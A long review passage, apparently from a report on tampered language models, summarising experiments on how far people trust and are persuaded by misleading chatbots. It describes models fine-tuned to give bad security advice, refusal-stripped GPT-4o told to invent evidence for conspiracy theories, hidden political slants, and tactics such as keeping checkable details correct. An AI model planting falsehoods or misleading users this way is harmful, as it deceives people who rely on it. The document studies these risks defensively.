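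Ideally, people trust a model more when it is more accurate. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls trust calibrated when it matches what the system can and can't do. If a chatbot gets 70% of tax questions right, a user with calibrated trust expects each of its tax answers to have about a 70% chance of being right.

Calibration of this kind is not enough to protect someone from a planted falsehood. Suppose a tampered model gives one false answer in every 1,000, and a user is 99.9% confident in each answer. The user's confidence matches the model's accuracy exactly, but they still accept the falsehood. To avoid it, they would also need what researchers call discrimination, the ability to be less confident in the false answer than in the other 999.

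### A chatbot altered to give bad security advice

Lit and colleagues, from two Canadian universities, ran the experiment with 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals. The researchers told participants that their purpose was to test a new cybersecurity chatbot. Participants had to imagine that an employer had sent them a laptop to set up for working from home. Each person did five tasks on a virtual Windows computer, which recorded what they did. Participants had no internet access.

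The team had fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta. One gave sound advice, and the other gave bad advice with false justifications, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. Participants used the good version for the first three tasks, then the researchers switched them to the bad version for the last two without telling them. The order of the tasks varied, so some participants did each task with the good version and others did it with the bad one.

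The bad version fully qualified as a tampered model because it misled people about security but guided them correctly through the Windows menus. The table shows how many participants trusted each version.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted the good version | Trusted the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 9 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Firewall | Open two ports that should stay closed | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 |
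| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 8 of 8 | 4 of 6 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 8 of 9 | 1 of 5 |
| Screen lock | Turn it off or set the longest delay | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| All tasks | | 34 of 42 | 11 of 28 |

Trust fell from 81% of ratings to 39%, but many people still followed the bad advice. Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all of it and four followed some. Each participant had two tasks with bad advice, so that should come to 20 tasks, but elsewhere they count only 16 out of 30. By either count, participants followed the bad advice in at least half of these tasks, more often than they said they trusted it.

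The true gap between trust and reliance may be wider than the measured one. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from one to five, and the researchers counted a four or five as trust and a one or two as distrust. They classified a three partly by whether the participant had followed the chatbot's advice, which makes the two measures agree more than they otherwise would.

Participants mostly became suspicious when the advice clashed with something they already knew. Most could see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked, even without technical knowledge. Two antivirus programs can interfere with each other, but the advice to run a second one was more convincing because it seems reasonable that it would catch what the first one missed.

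Mistakes in the directions also reduced trust, even when they were unrelated to the quality of the advice. One participant lost all trust in the chatbot after trying to apply its firewall instructions in the wrong program. Another raised his trust rating from two to three during the screen-lock task, apparently because the chatbot correctly told him where to find the setting. He later said he would not have turned the lock off. An attacker could exploit this by making sure that whatever users can easily check is correct.

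None of the participants concluded that the chatbot was compromised. One woman said she took its last few answers "with a grain of salt" but still thought it could be helpful. Some also accepted dubious advice that the good version gave by accident, such as waiting 30 minutes before locking the screen.

With only 15 people, the experiment can show that such behaviour occurs but not how common it is. If 12 of 15 followed at least some bad advice, the true share among similar people could be from about 55% to 93%. The setting also encouraged compliance. Participants were instructed to complete each task "based on the advice of the AI chatbot" and had no other source to consult. One participant wrote that he trusted the chatbot because he had been told to use it.

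Everyone used the good version first, so the experiment also can't show whether three rounds of good advice made people more willing to accept the bad advice, a question that matters for tampered models. Lit and colleagues thought participants had either built up enough trust to excuse the bad advice or judged each task afresh, but could not tell which.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

People who don't know the subject can judge an answer only by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now superseded, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

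The researchers measured discrimination by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating how often a participant had given the right one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants averaged about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%.

Participants were also overconfident about the multiple-choice answers, partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so anyone expecting its usual accuracy would have overestimated it. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why participants struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, because people who could recognise wrong answers would have rated them lower whatever the model's average accuracy.

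Longer explanations from GPT-3.5 made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third type gave only the answer and the model's level of certainty, in about nine words. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but their discrimination between right and wrong answers was about the same for the long explanations (54%) and the shortest type (57%).

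Participants also rated answers as less likely to be correct when the explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, participants judged the answers more accurately. UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, presented this as a way to help users separate fact from fiction. But it works only if the model's internal probability is lower when its answer is wrong. Churina and colleagues found that models trained on false texts gave the false answers without becoming noticeably more uncertain, so a tampered model's wording could match its internal probability and still express high confidence in a planted falsehood.

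Participants had reason to rely on the model in this experiment. For the multiple-choice questions, they also picked an answer themselves, and 82% of their choices matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, they had no better source than the model.

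Studies of medical answers have found similar results. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from patients on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors graded the model's answers for accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people rated a mix of doctors' and GPT-3's answers without knowing the source of each.

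| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | Would look for more information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Doctors on HealthTap | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.94 |

The study's title overstates these results. People rated the low-accuracy answers about the same as the doctors' answers, and none of the differences in the table was statistically significant. The low-accuracy group included any answer that most of the doctors graded "maybe" or worse, so many of these answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than dangerous. The experiment shows that lay readers can't easily spot a weak medical answer, but it doesn't show how they would react to a deliberate lie about a drug.

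The doctors' answers were also hard to read. One, about taping fingers for American football, is full of spelling mistakes. Participants said they understood the model's answers better, which may explain part of their preference. Because the main experiment hid the source, it measured trust in the text rather than trust in AI. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned author labels to the answers. People trusted accurate GPT-3 answers more when the label named a doctor than when it named an AI system, but the label made no clear difference to their trust in inaccurate ones.

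*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a more recent study, measures false trust, which is the share of the answers a user accepts that are wrong. If someone accepts 80 answers and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. The study found that people accepted more answers when they could read the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when participants saw points both for and against the answer, but a tampered model is unlikely to give points against a falsehood planted in it.

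A single planted falsehood would hardly change an overall figure for false trust, just as the general-purpose test missed PoisonGPT's changed fact. A researcher would have to calculate the figure for the chosen topic alone.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI systems, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. People can compare that evidence with the question, but they have nothing to compare it with when a model cites a clinical trial they have never heard of.

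### Right four times, then wrong

A tampered model will have answered many questions correctly before a user asks about the topic the tampering targets. The closest test of how those correct answers affect people is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave participants 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and asked how sure they were of each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer.

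In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to its answer. In some groups, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Final question | Correct answers revealed | Switched after four true answers | Switched after four false answers |
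|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | The one they were surest about, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | The one they were surest about, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most relevant to a planted falsehood, because the chatbot always argued for a false answer in the last conversation. Participants had been 95% sure of the true answer on average. Among those who had learned that the chatbot was right four times, two-thirds gave up the true answer. The chatbot's record made no significant difference when participants could not tell whether it had been right.

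In the first two experiments, the chatbot's final answer was true for about half of the participants. In the first experiment, 24 people saw a false final answer after four true ones, and 96% of them accepted it.

Jones and colleagues found that trust in the chatbot was high from the start and fell only when people learned of its mistakes. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, with 263 decision-makers recruited online, people switched to GPT-5's answer in 83% of first conversations in which it disagreed with them. The figure was 90% after four right answers and 55% after two right and two wrong.

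It is hard to say how much a good record adds to the trust people already have. The rise in acceptance from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant, but it understates the effect because more of the early claims were true. In a fairer but unplanned comparison, acceptance rose from 74% to 90%. A good record probably makes people somewhat more likely to accept a planted falsehood, but many would have accepted it anyway.

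Here too, people relied on the chatbot more than their stated trust would suggest. In the first experiment, people who had received four false answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They still adopted its answer 61% of the time in the last conversation, even though the instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong.

Participants were also bad at recognising deliberate deception. The same group rated the likelihood that the chatbot had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. A user who notices a false answer from a tampered model may therefore assume it is an ordinary error and keep using the model.

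The experimental setting helps explain why these figures are unusually high. The chatbot argued its case, while a tampered model may state a falsehood without arguing for it. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and nobody earned extra money for correct answers. The questions had little personal importance, and the researchers measured the effect immediately. People may be much harder to persuade on a political question or one about their own health.

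### Why people defer to a chatbot

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) attributes trust in chatbots mainly to mental shortcuts. People tend to defer to machines even when they have conflicting information, which psychologists call automation bias. They also assume that a system that seems knowledgeable is right, and they take fluent, polite language as a sign of competence. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople whose goals are set by the company that runs them. They present an argument and no new experiment, so evidence for each cause has to come from elsewhere.

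Jones and colleagues provide some evidence of automation bias. Half of the people in their third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line giving the correct answer according to the AI assistant. In the last round, 17% of them gave up a true answer they had been very sure of, while the researchers would have expected about 3% to switch by chance. But nobody saw the same line attributed to a person, so some of the switching may be ordinary deference to any adviser.

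Conversation was much more effective, with 42% switching. This suggests that the chatbot's argument, or the experience of talking to it, persuades people more than just knowing that a machine gave an answer. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, compared with 65% for human advisers. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI system, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the rest. GPT-5's advantage probably came from its longer and better-informed arguments.

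The evidence on fluency is less direct. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations but not how well they read. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study found the model's answers clearer and more trustworthy, but the researchers had not varied clarity. A better test would give people the same false claim in polished and clumsy wording.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in their review of chatbot design research, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, describe a perception that chatbots are neutral or objective. This could matter a great deal for a planted bias, because people may be less suspicious of a slanted answer if they think the chatbot is impartial. None of the experiments described here isolates that effect. Shekar and colleagues found a little evidence against it for medical advice, where people preferred advice labelled with a doctor's name to advice labelled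 as AI.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe people who notice a chatbot's mistakes in their own field but still trust it in fields they can't judge. Jones and colleagues saw something similar in their second experiment, where nobody learned the correct answers. In the early conversations, participants were more likely to resist the chatbot when it argued for false answers, apparently because they were sure of their own. In the last conversation, when they were unsure, catching its earlier mistakes had not made them more wary, and they followed it as readily as people whose chatbot had always been right.

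Of all these causes, past accuracy has the strongest support, provided that people find out about it. But the experiments tested accuracy only on similar questions within a single session. They did not test whether months of good recipes and working code make someone more likely to believe a chatbot about a vaccine.

### Whether people check

Most of these experiments made checking impossible or forbade it. Lit and colleagues cut off the internet, Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the short-answer questions, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted consulting outside sources. These restrictions were necessary to isolate the effect of the answers, but they mean the results describe people who don't check and can't show how common such people are.

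Shekar and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to look for more information. Average ratings were between 3.6 and 4 out of 5, with no significant difference between accurate and inaccurate answers. If people acted on those intentions, they would check quite often, but they would not focus on the inaccurate answers. Participants were also only imagining themselves as patients, and saying they would check takes less effort than checking.

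One reason people don't check answers may be that they think false ones mostly affect others. In a large survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, summarised by Lit and colleagues, people worried about misinformation from chatbots but thought they were unlikely to encounter it themselves.

Occasional checks are a weak defence against a model with a single planted falsehood. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is false, and a user checks 20 answers chosen at random. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so the user would almost certainly conclude that the model is reliable.

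Such checks could make the falsehood more convincing. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, two groups received four true answers followed by a false one. One group had learned that the earlier answers were right, and 67% of its members accepted the falsehood, compared with 38% of the other group. Someone who checks a chatbot's answers on history and cooking and finds no mistakes is in much the same position as the first group. In the first two experiments, where people were unsure of their own answers, the figures were much closer, at 95% and 90%. The effect may therefore matter most for falsehoods that contradict something the user already believes.

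None of these studies tested a model that was right about everything except one planted falsehood. Jones and colleagues came closest, but their chatbot's true and false answers concerned the same kinds of question, and it had instructions to argue for both. In a direct test, people would use an accurate chatbot for several weeks on their own questions, and then half of these people would get one false answer from it on a new subject. A third group would get the same false answer from a chatbot they had never used. If participants could use the web freely, the researchers could also record who opened a source before accepting the answer.

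## How far a misleading model changes what people believe

Someone can follow a chatbot's advice while doubting it, as Lit and colleagues' participants did with the firewall, so following advice doesn't by itself show that a belief has changed. To measure changes in belief, researchers ask people how sure they are of a claim, let them talk to a model and then ask again. Several teams have done this with models instructed to mislead, slant their answers or persuade.

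### A model that argues for a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

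In most of the experiments, the model had a system prompt with instructions to build the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and persist if the participant changed the subject. It was also allowed to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the consent form included a warning that some information might be inaccurate. They learned only afterwards that the model had been trying to mislead them. They sent four or five messages on average, and in the first three studies a typical conversation lasted between five and six minutes.

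The first study, with 1,092 people, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had fine-tuned to remove nearly all its refusals. This was close to a fully tampered model, with altered weights and a misleading system prompt. Participants initially thought their theory was about 55% likely to be true. Belief rose by nearly 14 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by about 12 when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

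In the paper's main example, a participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The model described "classified documents" and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air, and the participant's rating rose from 49% to 99%. Arguing for a theory usually increased belief in it only slightly, however. Only 8% of those who heard the case for their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard the case against.

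None of the four studies had a group that rated the theory twice without any persuasion, so some of each change could come from answering the question twice. But the two groups began at about the same level and ended roughly 26 points apart, which repeated questioning can't explain.

Participants chose their own theories, and not all of these were clearly false. They included the claim that the Moon landings were a hoax, but also the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. Some people who became more convinced of their theory were therefore not obviously moving away from the truth. The effect didn't depend on disputed theories, though. Belief that the September 11 attacks were an inside job rose by 19 points, although few participants had chosen that theory. People who heard the case for one theory also became somewhat more inclined to believe others that the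 conversation hadn't mentioned.

Before and after the conversations, participants also rated their agreement with the sentence "I generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Trust rose by 0.37 points among people who heard the case against their theory and by 0.51 among those whom the model had misled. The gap is small, but if people had sensed that the model was misleading them, their trust would probably have risen less than the other group's.

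In the first two studies, people also rated the misleading model as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. In the revised paper's pooled analysis, people rated the debunking model higher. The paper doesn't explain the reversal, so these ratings don't settle which model people preferred. Ghosh and colleagues cite research on everyday use in which users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked moving them towards false beliefs than to ordinary helpful ones. Whichever model people preferred in the studies, an operator who watched only satisfaction scores could easily miss a planted falsehood.

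Everyone the model had misled then read a notice that the AI might have given them false information. They also talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim. After this correction, belief fell by 17.7 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second, ending a few points lower than before the experiment.

So people had not become attached to their new belief, at least not within a few minutes. But few real corrections would be this good, because the correcting model knew exactly what the person had heard and reached them before they had repeated it to anyone or read more about it. A user of a tampered chatbot would usually not know there was anything to correct. The low ratings may also be partly a reaction to the deception, since people who have just learned that someone deceived them may want to show that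 they are no longer fooled.

### When the model has to stick to the truth

The second study used GPT-4o with OpenAI's normal safeguards and found similar effects. The safeguards did not stop the model from arguing for conspiracy theories when instructed to in the system prompt. For the third study, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. They had an AI system with web access score the models' claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

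| Study | Model | Belief after the case for the theory | Belief after the case against | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +14 | −12 | 70 | 79 |
| Second | Standard GPT-4o | +12 | −13 | 77 | 89 |
| Third | Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +5 | −11 | 90 | 91 |

The instruction to be truthful cut the misleading effect by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.8, and left the debunking effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed, often because it started to but changed position as it brought in accurate information. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points.

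Costello and colleagues also looked at the conversations in which the model did argue for the theory. The January version of the paper says the effect on belief was reduced by 67% in these conversations, but this doesn't fit its other figures. If 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the average over all of them was a rise of 4.8, the remaining 85% must have raised it by about 8 points. That is two-thirds of the 11.9-point rise in the second study, so the 67% looks like the share of the effect that remained. A model that kept to accurate claims and still argued for the conspiracy was therefore a good deal more persuasive than the overall average suggests.

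It could do this because accurate statements can mislead. A model arguing that the CIA killed President Kennedy can describe real CIA plots against foreign leaders, leave out the evidence about the gunman and let the reader draw the conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. In the first study, where the model was free to lie, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 13.4 points. Those conversations were not assigned to be accurate, so they may have differed in other ways, such as which theories people had picked.

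A system prompt instruction to be truthful offers little protection against an attacker, because anyone who can plant a falsehood in the prompt can also delete the instruction. It can help an honest operator whose model has picked up false content elsewhere, but only if the model can still tell that the content is false. GPT-4o evidently could, since its accuracy rose when the prompt asked for accuracy. Such an instruction might do little against falsehoods planted through thorough training, which mostly survived Slocum and colleagues' appeals to common sense.

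The fourth study, with 1,272 people, tested four newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) with their developers' normal safeguards. The prompt again allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to argue for the conspiracy theories, while the other three complied. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this kind of instruction, but fine-tuning can remove that resistance. FAR.AI had removed GPT-4o's refusals this way in the first study, and anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model.

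### Covert slants and false verdicts

Costello and colleagues' models argued openly for one side, whereas a tampered chatbot is more likely to look like a source of information. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested such chatbots on 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. They added hidden text to participants' messages to make GPT-3.5 answer as a liberal would for one group and as a conservative would for another. A third group got a neutral version. The researchers told participants about the slant only at the end.

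In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage in a few US states that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on wildlife trade). About 81% began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine, and only around 6% asked for the model's opinion. Looking up a topic this way is much closer to ordinary use than debating a conspiracy theory.

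In Fisher and colleagues' study, a chatbot's political slant affected participants' views. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of moving in a conservative direction as Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the odds were about four times as high for members of both parties. The liberal chatbot had no clear effect on views of these topics. The researchers think this was because the neutral chatbot had already made people more favourable to them, leaving little room for a further shift. The results were the same among people who had known nothing about the topics beforehand.

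In the second task, participants imagined being a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Both groups moved away from their own party's position, after an average of about five messages.

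About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions had shifted about as much as those of users who hadn't noticed. Noticing the bias may still give some protection, because the groups were small and people who notice bias may also be more or less easily persuaded than others. The result is consistent with Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which most participants noticed the system's mistakes and many copied them anyway.

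The slanted chatbots used about the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal version emphasized equity and vulnerable residents. An answer with this kind of planted bias may contain no false statements, in which case fact-checking would not reveal the bias.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, studied false verdicts a sentence or two long, which are closer to a planted falsehood. They showed 1,192 Americans 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia, and asked them to rate how true each one seemed from 1 to 5. An AI system then called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict,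 while others also saw a reason that GPT-3 had written.

One of the false headlines claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive system called this true and added details about a national bus tour. Across the false headlines, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32. Deceptive verdicts also lowered belief in true headlines, and deceptive reasons lowered it further. These effects are measured against honest feedback, which pushes people towards the truth, so the deceptive verdict itself probably accounts for only part of the 0.71 points.

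The paper's title says that deceptive systems are more convincing than honest ones, which goes further than these results. Danry and colleagues measured how much people's ratings changed after an explanation. Someone who already rates a true headline as probably true can't raise that rating much when an honest system agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees. The larger changes after deceptive explanations may therefore be due more to people's initial ratings than to deception being more persuasive. The researchers also did not include this comparison in their preregistered plan.

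The trivia results are less reliable because the researchers mislabelled at least one statement. They treated "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classed an explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation ended up with a correct belief.

Bad logic made the deception less effective. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the reason did not support the verdict than when it did. In the bus-tour example, the reason doesn't quite show that the event happened, and a careful reader could notice this without knowing anything about Planned Parenthood. But if a tampered model only states a false dosage or date, the reader has no reasoning to examine.

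### The large persuasion studies

Two studies published in December 2025 measured persuasion on a much larger scale. They help show which features of a model's answers change people's minds, though neither was about planted falsehoods.

The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* after a July preprint. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations took nine minutes on average. Across all conditions, the models shifted opinion by about 9 points out of 100, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

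Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. The most persuasive was giving many facts and pieces of evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than a point. Across the strategies, they estimated that each extra checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

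Making more claims also led to more mistakes. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The researchers found no evidence that people find false claims more convincing. When they told a model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims.

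Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarized this more simply, reporting that AI systems are equally persuasive whether they are telling the truth or lying. The fabrication test is weak support for that, because false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Costello and colleagues' third study seems to contradict it, since their model was much less effective at misleading people when it had to be truthful.

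The two results probably differ because of their subjects. A political question, such as the level of a tax, has true arguments on both sides, so a model can argue either side at length without lying. A conspiracy theory usually has few true facts in its favour, so a model that makes only true claims soon runs out of arguments. Most planted falsehoods would be like the conspiracy theory, so a model asked for evidence that a vaccine contains microchips, for example, would have to make it up.

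Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a small model can be persuasive. They had a second model choose the most convincing reply from at least 12 drafts by an open-weight Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This raised the Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore not need a very large model to defend a planted claim, though the selection model was trained on more than 56,000 persuasive conversations.

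The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, concerned elections. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and by more among people who had opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

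Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison makes chatbots look slightly more persuasive than they are, because a person who rates a candidate 3 points higher on a 100-point scale has usually not changed their vote, and because advertisements compete with many other messages.

Lin and colleagues told their models to stick to facts. Most of the claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more factual errors, both in the United States and in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. No one had tampered with these models, yet participants still received false claims in support of a candidate. Anyone looking for signs of tampering in a model's political answers would therefore have to allow for this imbalance.

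The largest effects in that study, more than 10 points, concerned a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, a researcher explains that people respond less to new evidence when they have already heard many arguments. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by 2024, and probably much less about psychedelics policy. This pattern agrees with Fisher and colleagues' results on obscure topics and suggests that a planted falsehood would be most persuasive on a subject people have hardly thought about.

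### From a long argument to one false sentence

Most of these models were meant to persuade and had several turns to do it. A tampered model may instead include a single false claim in an otherwise correct answer. The effect of sustained persuasion can't be directly converted into the effect of a single claim, but some of the experiments include shorter messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues had some people read a single 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. With GPT-4o, the conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the message, which implies that the message shifted opinion by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41). The same calculation for GPT-4.5 also gives about 7. The message alone therefore had most of the effect of a conversation.

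Other teams disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, found a clear difference in the opposite task, reducing false beliefs. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, talking with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts did. However, the model could also respond to each person's own theory, which the list did not do.

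Even a 200-word message is much longer than one false sentence, and Costello and colleagues' misleading models made dozens of factual claims in a conversation. By Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 points per claim, a single planted claim would barely shift an opinion, but that estimate is for opinions on policy, which depend on many considerations. Tampering may succeed if the user simply believes the false claim. Someone who asks what time the polling station closes and gets the wrong time can believe the answer completely without changing any political opinion.

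Participants in the persuasion studies had already rated the claim before they heard a case for changing their minds, and Costello and colleagues chose people who could give reasons on both sides. A user who asks a factual question usually has no earlier belief to give up. If that user trusts the chatbot as readily as people did in Jones and colleagues' experiments, a single answer could take them from no belief to near certainty. The same experiments showed that when a falsehood contradicts something the user is sure of, a bare statement is less likely to persuade them than a conversation.

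Secrecy may make a tampered model more effective than these experiments suggest. Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Costello and colleagues' participants had at least read a warning about inaccurate information. People who expect an argument can prepare to resist it, while users of an ordinary chatbot have no reason to. Fisher and colleagues gave no warning and found clear effects in short, search-like conversations. However, they had no comparison group that knew about the slant, so their study can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

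A record of accuracy could increase a misleading model's effect on people's beliefs, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But Danry and colleagues' system changed what people believed even though about half of its verdicts were wrong.

The effect is also weaker in everyday use than in a survey. Survey participants had agreed to read what the model wrote, and most had little to distract them. A real user may skim past a false sentence, get a different answer from a search or a friend, or not care enough to remember it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to hold long, demanding political conversations with an AI system. This doubt applies more to a model that tries to win users over to a party or a conspiracy theory than to one that plants falsehoods, which doesn't require a long conversation.

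How much a planted bias changes people's beliefs may depend more on repetition than on the strength of any single answer. The model in Fisher and colleagues' study had about five messages to influence each person, but a slanted assistant that someone consults every day could repeat the same slant in hundreds of answers. Single-session experiments can't show whether the effects would add up or wear off as the user got used to the slant.

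### How long the change lasts

The best figures on how long these effects last come from the large political studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after the same period. At those rates, a 10-point shift would shrink to 3 or 4 points after a month. Both teams measured opinions about policies or candidates, and most of the claims participants heard were accurate.

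Costello and colleagues have no comparable figure for the misleading conversations about conspiracy theories, because they rightly corrected the false claims immediately. Their experiments therefore show how easily a fresh belief can be reversed, but not how long it would last if nobody intervened. Fisher and colleagues and Danry and colleagues also measured only immediate effects and told participants about the deception at the end.

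The debunking experiments after the two shootings give indirect evidence about how long changed beliefs last. Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked participants about a different event one or two months later. People whom the model had talked out of a theory about the first attack on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second, with about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. The Kirk conversations had no such effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though people scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. These results are about correcting beliefs, and a false belief might fade faster than a correction because the person keeps meeting accurate information, or more slowly because nobody around them mentions the subject.

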